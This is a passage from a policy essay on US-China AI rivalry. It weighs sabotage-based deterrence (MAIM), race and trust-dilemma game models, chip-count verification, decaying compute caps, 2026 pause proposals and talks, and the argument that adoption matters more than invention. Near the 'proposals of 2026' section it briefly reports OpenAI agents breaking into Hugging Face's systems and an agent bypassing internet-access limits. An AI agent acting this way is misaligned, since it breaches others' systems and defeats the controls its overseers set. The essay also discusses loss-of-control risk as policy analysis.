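MIRI would draw a much earlier line, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier development requires. Factories and big clusters of chips are far easier to monitor than the division of labour between a researcher and an AI model. But states would then be deterring advanced AI development as such, and would give up or postpone many of its benefits, whereas MAIM is meant to stop only the most dangerous use.

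### Seeing it in time

Suppose an intelligence recursion takes six months, spies need two months to recognise it, and the government takes another month to decide what to do. That leaves three months for sabotage. A recursion that took three weeks would be over before the spies recognised it. No one has yet observed a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years, while MIRI thinks it could plausibly go too fast for a response.

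Even a slow recursion might be hard to detect from outside, because the evidence that matters is in a company's internal records and its private judgement of its own models. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold for AI Frontiers, argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates this difficulty. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), one of the earliest responses to MAIM, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, warns that uncertainty would lead each government to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

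Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they needn't rely on spies. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten a response to activity it couldn't yet see to gain the right to inspect it. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but that is ordinary blackmail, which states tend to resist.

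Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this and say MAIM would at least give governments a reason to reveal more. They are partly right, because governments would also be frightened and have bad intelligence without MAIM. But under MAIM, they would be expected to plan in advance to act on that intelligence.

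### Would sabotage work?

For now the attacker has many advantages. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and most laboratories have weak security. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Attacks that slow a project down look feasible, but stopping a project entirely is much harder.

Developers monitor training runs and save copies of the model along the way. If a saboteur corrupts a run, the developers can return to the last good copy, losing some time and computing. Malicious software that destroys hardware also does limited damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips have different designs and owners, and an operator who notices the attack can switch off the power. In the war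 games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them, though he admits that the sample is small.

Delay matters because the threat of attack has to outweigh what a state hopes to gain by continuing its project. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the attempt will leave it worse off even if it succeeds. MAIM begins as deterrence by denial. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid one.

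A simple calculation shows the problem. Let *V* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any further harm the state suffers when sabotage succeeds. Count the result of stopping voluntarily as zero. The threat deters a state that weighs gains and losses evenly only if

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

If *V* is 100 and sabotage works nine times in ten, *C* has to be more than about 11. If sabotage works half the time, *C* has to be more than 100, so the punishment must be larger than the prize. When the prize is world domination, only something like a major war is that large. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment, which is usually less stable. Cautious leaders might be deterred by a smaller punishment, since they would hate to lose an enormous investment, but leaders who expect their rival to dominate them otherwise might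 take almost any gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond by claiming less for MAIM. The original paper foresaw a world in which no power would dare to attempt a strategic monopoly. In their reply, they say the proposal would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. Threats aimed at automated research would push that state towards safer methods, and it would have to spend money and time protecting its project. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what kind of opponent they faced. They also hope only to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement that they can verify. This version is easier to defend, but it is closer to a way of slowing a race than to a guarantee that nobody will win one.

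### Data centres as targets

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. It draws as much electricity as a city and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state couldn't easily put one underground, mainly because of that heat. A rival would probably notice the construction and could threaten to attack the site while the digging was still under way.

Physical attack looks practical because AI computing is concentrated at a small number of sites, and that may not last. Suppose ten equal sites can finish a training run in four months, and an attack at the start destroys six of them. The remaining four would need ten months, if they could work together just as efficiently. The attacker would have launched a missile strike on another country to gain a six-month delay. To cause a delay of several years, it would have to destroy nearly every site, along with any commercial data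 centre the government could take over as a replacement. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The number of targets depends on how developers use their computing. MAIM was designed with huge training runs in mind, where many thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. But SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic now use a small share of their computing for pre-training. In much of post-training, copies of the model practise separately and pool their results, which probably makes the work easier to spread over several sites. If so, the big campuses will remain valuable, but destroying one will accomplish less than it would have in 2024.

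Rebuilding would depend more on chips than on buildings. A country can put up a warehouse quickly, but it needs tens of thousands of advanced processors to fill it, most of them from Taiwan. An attacker that also blocked the supply of chips could impose a much longer delay, but to do so it would have to cut off its own supply or its allies' as well, or go to war over Taiwan. The trained model, the destroyed data centre's most valuable product, would survive if someone had kept a copy elsewhere.

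Reports of strikes on data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 Iran war suggest that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, and that owners can't assume a commercial building is safe. But they can't show that bombing stops a frontier programme, because the leading American companies don't depend on the Gulf for their most important work. They also don't show that such an attack can stay limited, since the fighting had already begun. MAIM depends on a nuclear power deciding to put up with an attack on its own territory in peacetime.

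### Keeping it limited

Hendrycks and Khoja use an American threat to show that vague red lines can work, but the same threat also weakens their argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If that threat protects the power grid, it may well protect data centres. Chinese leaders deciding whether to sabotage an American project would have to weigh possible domination later against possible nuclear war now, and they might prefer to wait. A missile strike would be riskier still. The United States could deliberately increase these risks by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

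Iran is an awkward precedent for the same reason. Unlike China, it couldn't threaten to destroy American cities, yet the United States still ended up fighting a full air campaign there in February 2026, five months after Hendrycks and Khoja drew the comparison.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that as laboratories get better at stopping cyberattacks, a rival could be left with only the threat of missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that secret attacks could lead both sides to expect to win, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country such as Russia, with little AI of its own, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leaders' models.

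Proponents of deterrence argue that attacking a project aimed at total dominance is self-defence, and that opinion will change as governments come to understand the stakes. It may, but at present training a model is a normal business activity and bombing a data centre is an act of war, and a country that bombs one will have to deal with the reaction of people who still see it that way.

### What a state gets for stopping

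The calculation above counted stopping as zero, which assumes that the rival stops too. The threat of sabotage is weaker if a state expects that, once it stops, its rival will go on and dominate it. If that outcome counts as a loss of 100, even sabotage that works nine times in ten has to come with further harm of more than about 122, instead of 11, to persuade the state to stop.

Under MAIM, each state is vulnerable to sabotage by the other. The United States can risk stopping its own project because it could still sabotage a Chinese one, and China can risk stopping for the same reason. This works only if both can see and disable each other's projects, and those conditions are already in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja think the pressure would lead states towards inspections and enforceable agreements, which they would otherwise have little reason to accept. MIRI would like researchers to study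 inducements as well, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI with a state that holds back.

Stopping also has to be better than winning. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American government that accepted MAIM would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic, and that its opponents could call any settlement a surrender to blackmail. Such a settlement would be hard to get past the Trump administration, given how Bessent talks about losing to China.

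### Exposed or protected?

The practical choice between MAIM and its rivals is what to do with data centres. MAIM requires them to stay exposed to attack, while Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and defended. He also wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, develops a similar plan, in which the country makes its AI industry resilient and prepares to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets AGI first.

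Which plan is safer depends on how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects the change to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a working weapon. In that case no single data centre is worth a war, and protecting them all makes both countries calmer. But if an intelligence explosion could produce a decisive advantage within months, a rival facing well-protected data centres would lose its milder options and have to choose between submitting and starting a much larger war. Each country would have to decide how to build its data centres before knowing which was true.

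## The case for agreed limits

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will eventually drive states to accept inspections and enforceable agreements. Supporters of agreed limits want the United States and China to go straight to such agreements. They think a race to superintelligence is bad even for the country that wins it, so calling it off would serve each government's own interests.

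### How a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) bases this argument on two assumptions made by people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper grants both points and considers what would happen next.

Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival would try to stop a project to build superintelligence. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived suddenly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it overcame their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear power that sees this coming has good reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and find that none helps much. China might not realise what superintelligence could do,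 but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but in that case the race is very close, and the United States doesn't have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

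An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they think the racers' premises make it more likely, because only very fast progress would give one state a decisive lead, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control each new system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as much time with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if pressure to keep up prevents a developer from stopping when a model fails one.

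Even if a state kept control of its artificial general intelligence system, the danger of a takeover at home would remain. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive if a small group held such power, especially if the group had built the system quickly and in secret.

Rendall and colleagues also name three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. On loss of control, they report that 40% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

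These arguments are strongest against people like Aschenbrenner and Bessent, who say that victory would settle everything. The more decisive they make the prize sound, the more reason they give China to attack and the more dangerous they imply an uncontrolled system would be. The arguments are much weaker against an official who expects AI to spread gradually and simply wants a strong American industry. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

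### Why states might race anyway

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes the usual reply as "if we don't build it, then they will". Katzke and Futerman take this reply seriously and illustrate it with numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it considers just as bad whether or not China keeps control. By these estimates, stopping is twice as dangerous as going ahead. A government that puts its own survival first will therefore go ahead, accepting a 10% risk to everyone else's survival as well as its own.

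The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere. Few defence ministries think this way, but Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on their doing so. In their example, even a purely selfish United States would be safer stopping its own development if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%.

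The case for agreed limits assumes that governments care more about survival than about dominance. This assumption is bigger than it looks, because a government that wants to dominate will count winning as a gain in itself and may prefer a risky victory to a safe draw. The Action Plan's epigraph about "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance suggests that the Trump administration might have that preference.

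Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that winning the race is less certain to bring dominance than racers think. The leader may need to be many generations ahead before it can dominate anyone, and a rival that can steal models won't fall that far behind. In their reconstruction of the racers' case as a prisoner's dilemma, they therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. They also lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the added dangers. The tie between racing alone and mutual restraint is only a weak reason to hold back, though, and they warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

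### Two models that seem to disagree

Here is another made-up table, with the American score first. Each country gets 0 if neither races, a country that races gets −10, and a country that comes second because it held back gets −20.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −20 | −10, −10 |

If the United States expects China to hold back, it should hold back too, because 0 is better than −10. If it expects China to race, it should race, because −10 is better than −20. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Both countries want mutual restraint, but either will race if it stops trusting the other to hold back.

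Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when a race has this form and when it is a true prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, and *x* the chance that a careful country still beats an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost *c* from accidents, misuse or conflict. When the other country is careful, accelerating pays if

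(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the careful country has a 30% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is below 16, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If it is above 16, mutual care becomes stable, as in the table.

The result assumes that exactly one country is certain to build AGI first, that a careful pace causes none of the extra harm, and that one country accelerating is enough to inflict all of it on both. The two countries also have to agree about the danger. If Washington put the harm at 5 and Beijing put it at 30, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would follow once it realised this. Such a disagreement is easy to imagine, since Trump has described the technology as "almost completely good".

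Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI appears. In this version, restraint is easier to keep up while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development pays well in the meantime. This suggests that governments should make an agreement early, and that it will be harder to keep if fast development earns more money along the way, as AI companies seem to believe. Two later papers are also fairly hopeful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

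Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much darker conclusion. In Tan's model a race is already under way, and each country is deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let *π* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* the prize, *D* the cost of a global disaster to each country and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything,

leader's payoff = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

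follower's payoff = −(1 − *π*)*D*

With a 90% chance of safety, a prize of 20, a disaster loss of 200 and a deployment cost of 8, the leader gets 18 − 20 − 8 = −10 and the follower gets −20, as in the table. If the disaster loss doubles to 400, the leader gets −30 and the follower gets −40. Deploying first is still better by 10 because the larger disaster hurts both countries equally.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prize values for which a country rationally deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off. In the example, a country wants to go first if the prize is worth more than about 9, but deployment does not break even until the prize is worth about 31, so the suicide region lies between those values. If the loss from the disaster rises to 400, the region extends from 9 to 53. A worse disaster therefore does not discourage deployment, but it increases the number of cases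 in which deployment is a mistake.

A country that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Deploying first then seems to cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If a disaster counts as a loss of 200, that reduction is worth 20, as much as the prize itself. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. The people who worry most about AI can therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they also believe their own system is more likely to be safe.

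Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it first appears. The disaster cancels out of Tan's comparison only because the rival will deploy anyway. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, it would avoid the danger altogether, and a larger disaster would be a stronger reason to wait. In the RAND model, too, the shared cost stops affecting the choice once the other country has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues describe governments that can still decide not to race, while Tan describes governments that have lost that option. An agreement therefore has to come before the race or stop both countries at once.

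Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. With the numbers above, a follower that could count on about 28% of the prize would have no reason to rush. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize, along with heavy liability for unsafe deployment. Courts might enforce both on companies within one country. Between states, prize-sharing has the same commitment problem as Aschenbrenner's deal, and it is unclear who could collect a fine from a government that had just acquired superintelligence.

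### Checking that the other side complies

In the table above, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to do the same. With the figures in *The Manhattan Trap*, where mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome, that threshold falls to about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But if second place were worth −100 in the table instead of −20, the United States would need to be 90% sure. Their argument assumes both that a race is terrible, which lowers the confidence required, and that losing one is terrible, which raises it.

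Verification could start with counting chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later compare the records with what they found in data centres. They would need access to SMIC as well as TSMC, and they would have to account for all the chips sold before the records began. Even a small error in the count could leave enough chips for a secret training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take four months on about 25,000 chips, if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. If a country owned two million of these chips and inspectors lost track of 2%, 40,000 would be missing.

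The next step is to look for the missing chips by **locating large data centres**. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge construction sites that satellites would easily spot. Satellite monitoring has the advantage of revealing only what a rival can already see. A gigawatt campus is hard to miss, but 25,000 chips that use 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, draw less than 40 megawatts, and a building that houses them could pass for an ordinary industrial site.

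Inspection would settle some doubts that satellites can't, but it creates what Katzke and Futerman, following the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, call the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who sees enough to be sure that a state is complying may also see things that help an enemy. States can reduce the problem by keeping their largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect superintelligence projects to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which arms control works best. Their expectation has become harder to believe since they wrote the paper, because GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates "high" for AI self-improvement, is a commercial product that people use for spreadsheets.

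Inspectors would therefore need **checks on workloads** to find out what the chips were doing. Katzke and Futerman mention on-chip controls, which might log how chips are used or block certain uses. A large pre-training run has a recognisable pattern of traffic between chips. Post-training is harder to identify, since copies of a model practising separately can look much like copies answering customers. If SemiAnalysis's estimates are right, a rule that covered only pre-training would miss most of the work. To tell post-training from ordinary use, inspectors might have to read code or internal records, which companies and armies least want to show them.

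Whistleblowers and outside auditors could report things that no instrument detects, such as an order to mislabel a training run. An American engineer could report a secret project to Congress or a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer who exposed one would take a much greater personal risk. Washington would therefore have less reason than Beijing to be reassured by an absence of reports from the other side's laboratories.

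None of these methods has to catch every cheat by itself. If four of them each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, and their failures were independent, the project would have only a 13% chance of escaping all four. The failures wouldn't be fully independent, though, because chips from an undeclared factory would be missing from the chip count and would also supply a site that inspectors had no reason to visit.

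Agreed limits need enforcement as well as a way to detect violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the conflict a race would cause may be enough to make states comply. That seems optimistic, since the same fear hasn't stopped the Trump administration from declaring a race. The obvious fallback is sabotage of the kind MAIM involves, despite its dangers.

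### A compute limit gets weaker

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing would lose force over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. After *t* years the requirement is

operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 3^*t*

and the number of chips falls with it:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a four-month run |
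|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 25,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 930 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 100 |

A hundred chips fit into 13 ordinary servers. If inspectors could reliably find any cluster of 1,000 chips or more, they could enforce a cap at today's 10²⁶ operations for about three years. Better chips would shorten that period, as would methods of spreading one training run across many small sites.

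Governments could lower the cap by two-thirds every year, but they would soon be policing universities and mid-sized firms. They could also limit the total computing available for AI research, which would slow the search for better algorithms. An agreement might therefore reduce the threefold rate, though probably not to zero. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic improvements will in the long run let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that such improvements would make control harder. A compute limit can provide a delay of several years, and its value depends on what governments and researchers do in that time.

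### The proposals of 2026

Rendall and colleagues review the main proposals, many of which have precedents in the early nuclear age. They include an outright moratorium, an international agency to regulate superintelligence, and an international body with a monopoly on the most advanced research. The model for the monopoly is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. China could make the same objection to any plan that froze an American lead.

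Rendall and colleagues count two 2026 plans among the calls for international restrictions or a moratorium: *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, and *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. Timing is difficult for any such plan. Starting restrictions now would cost governments money and reduce economic growth before most officials are convinced of the danger. Waiting until an intelligence explosion begins would cost less, but governments would have to agree that it had begun, and by the reasoning of both game models they would then be under the greatest pressure to cheat.

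Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Starting with companies has a practical advantage over a treaty, because the first step doesn't need China's consent. Evaluators already working inside American laboratories could also give a later agreement something to build on. But the proposal leaves global cooperation, the hardest step, until last, and American companies that slowed down together would still have to worry about Chinese ones.

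OpenAI has tried pausing training on its own. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. So a leading company can pause for safety reasons and remain a leading company, at least if the pause is short. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and its competitors were free to continue.

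### What the two governments have agreed

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI but gave them different names. The American announcement of 25 September described a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two sides will discuss systems far more capable than humans.

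According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting produced a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The promise sounds broader than the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also harder to check, because an officer is involved whether given ten seconds or an hour to approve a list of targets. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise under pressure. The Soviet Union built a system, known as "dead hand", to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and a state that was falling behind might again find automation appealing.

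In their public remarks in Shenzhen, the two presidents were further apart than Bessent's account suggests. Xi asked for coordination on safety, and Trump rejected global regulation. Trump can accept the incident channel and the promise about military decisions without contradicting himself, because neither limits how capable an AI American companies may build. The kind of treaty Katzke and Futerman want would set such a limit and would also need inspectors.

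Bessent's other promise, that officials would exchange methods for testing models, is more modest and may be easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues think that cooperation on safety research could succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail, because no state gains when its rival loses control of an AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The case for sharing testing methods is less clear, because a good test of what a model can do also helps its developers make it more capable.

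## China's aims, and the case that adoption matters more than arriving first

Supporters of racing, deterrence and agreed limits all expect the arrival of AGI or superintelligence to decide who holds power. People who put adoption first think power goes to the countries that use a technology most widely, whoever invents it. Many of them add that the Chinese government seems to agree. If so, the United States may be racing to build AGI against a country that is aiming for wide adoption instead.

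### Why using a technology can matter more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the historical case that adoption matters more than arriving first in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which many industries can use and which keep improving, do little for the whole economy for decades, because each industry has to find its own uses for them, buy new equipment and retrain people. By the time the large gains arrive, rivals have had the invention for years, and the countries differ mainly in how far they have spread it. Ding thinks the usual account, in which a country invents something important, dominates the new industry while profits are high and overtakes its rivals, gets the timing wrong.

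In Ding's account, adoption depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, professional bodies and technical standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. Those engineers are needed because the few researchers who invent a technology can't adapt it to thousands of different firms themselves.

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany was the leading scientific power, and its companies made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States won hardly any Nobel Prizes in that period, yet it overtook Britain as the leading economy. By 1913 it produced more per person than Britain and much more than Germany.

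Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools, the machines that cut metal to a precise shape. American armouries had spent decades learning to make muskets with parts so alike that a soldier could swap them without filing. The British army was impressed enough to buy American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield in the 1850s. American firms then carried the method from one industry to the next. During the Civil War Brown & Sharpe, a Rhode Island company, designed a milling machine for a musket maker that needed to cut the spiral grooves in drill bits. Manufacturers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars bought similar machines to solve the same kinds of problems.

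People had to be trained to run and adapt these machines. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to pay for colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts", and these colleges trained many mechanical engineers. Engineering societies promoted standard sizes for screws and other parts. Britain had invented many of the early machine tools but trained most of its engineers through apprenticeships. Germany had excellent technical colleges, though Ding thinks their mechanical engineering had weaker links to factories.

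The United States also had huge natural resources and high wages, which made machines worth buying, so it is hard to say how much the colleges contributed. Ding also has only three industrial revolutions to study. And a lead in one industry can matter in war even if it adds little to national income. When the British navy cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrates in the First World War, Germany used its lead in chemistry to make explosives with nitrogen from the air.

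Some made-up numbers show how the argument applies to AI. Suppose the best American model saves 12% of the cost of any work it is used for, and the best Chinese model saves 10%. American firms use AI in a fifth of their work and Chinese firms in two-fifths. Then

gain = saving where AI is used × share of work that uses it

The United States gains 2.4%, while China gains 4% despite having a weaker model. The United States could catch up by using AI in a third of its work or by building a model that saves 20%. While the two countries' models are only months apart, wider use looks easier. But if an American model suddenly saved 80%, the United States would gain 16% without wider use. The case for adoption therefore depends on leads in capability staying fairly small.

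It also doesn't follow that China will win. In a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, Ding argued that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict each other, so it isn't clear that China has any advantage in adoption. In a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS, for example, 83% of Chinese respondents said their organisations used generative AI, against 65% of Americans, but more of the American organisations had fully implemented it.

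### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar view from studying AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change the world, but over decades and through institutions that people control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a new method from building useful products, and both from the slower process of getting people and organisations to change how they work. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its doctors. Hospitals that rush may adopt tools that work badly. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool meant to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and independent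 researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

People who argue that adoption matters more than arriving first mainly compare AI to electric power. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, a change that took about 40 years. A company that adds a chatbot without changing how its office works may be making the same mistake.

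If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no invention will end the AI race, because most of the work comes afterward. They want governments to train people, help public services adopt AI and make society more resilient to misuse, instead of trying to keep the technology in a few hands.

### What if AI can spread itself?

People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI agent might do much of the equivalent work itself. It could read a company's manuals, rewrite its old software, train its staff and then do much of the company's work. In Ding's history, countries fell behind because they lacked engineers. If AI can do an engineer's job, a country could run as many AI engineers as its chips allow, and adoption that took 40 years with electricity might take five.

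AI research is a harder problem for the adoption view. An intelligence explosion requires AI to spread only through a few AI laboratories, where the staff are enthusiastic users, most of the work happens on computers, and the same company both builds the tool and uses it. Slow adoption in hospitals, factories and elsewhere would not delay it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI became superhuman at games such as Go because it could play millions of games against itself at almost no cost. For most valuable work, AI has to learn from real-world experience, which comes slowly because mistakes hurt people. A hospital, for example, can't practise on millions of patients. Regulators, insurers and managers also decide how much an agent may do, however capable it is. In research, experiments need chips and time, and a field can publish many more papers without making much more progress.

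These replies are more convincing about the economy than about AI laboratories. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement, but the model is still unreliable with office documents. Businesses will be slow to let such a system handle their accounts, but researchers may find it extremely useful because they can check its code and rerun a failed experiment. The history of electricity and machine tools is therefore a good reason to expect slow economic change, but a much weaker reason to rule out a sudden jump in capability.

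### What the Chinese government has asked for

Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to "turbocharge a wide range of sectors and services", and that AGI is not their goal. The best support for his claim is AI Plus, a policy issued in August 2025 by China's cabinet, the State Council. Cowhig, an American translator, describes it on his blog (2026) as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life, with no single budget or project. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

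AI Plus aims for more than 70% of the relevant users to have smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to have become an "intelligent" economy and society. The published plan doesn't explain exactly how officials will measure adoption. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, the country could meet the percentage targets without its factories producing any more, so the targets are better evidence of Beijing's aims than of its future results.

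The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in this direction. The Communist Party's recommendations for it, published in October 2025, called on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. According to Chan, the plan and a $138 billion state venture fund both prioritize robots and other AI that works in the physical world. In February, the commission that supervises the largest state-owned companies also told them to turn "research samples into industrial products", the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that Chan does see in China is meant to make the country self-sufficient in chips.

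Translation adds to the confusion about AGI. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to it in April 2023, some foreign readers saw a commitment to AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress in 2024 to fund a race to AGI, but its staff working paper *Two Loops* (2026) translates the phrase as "general AI" and links it to goals such as "increasing manufacturing productivity".

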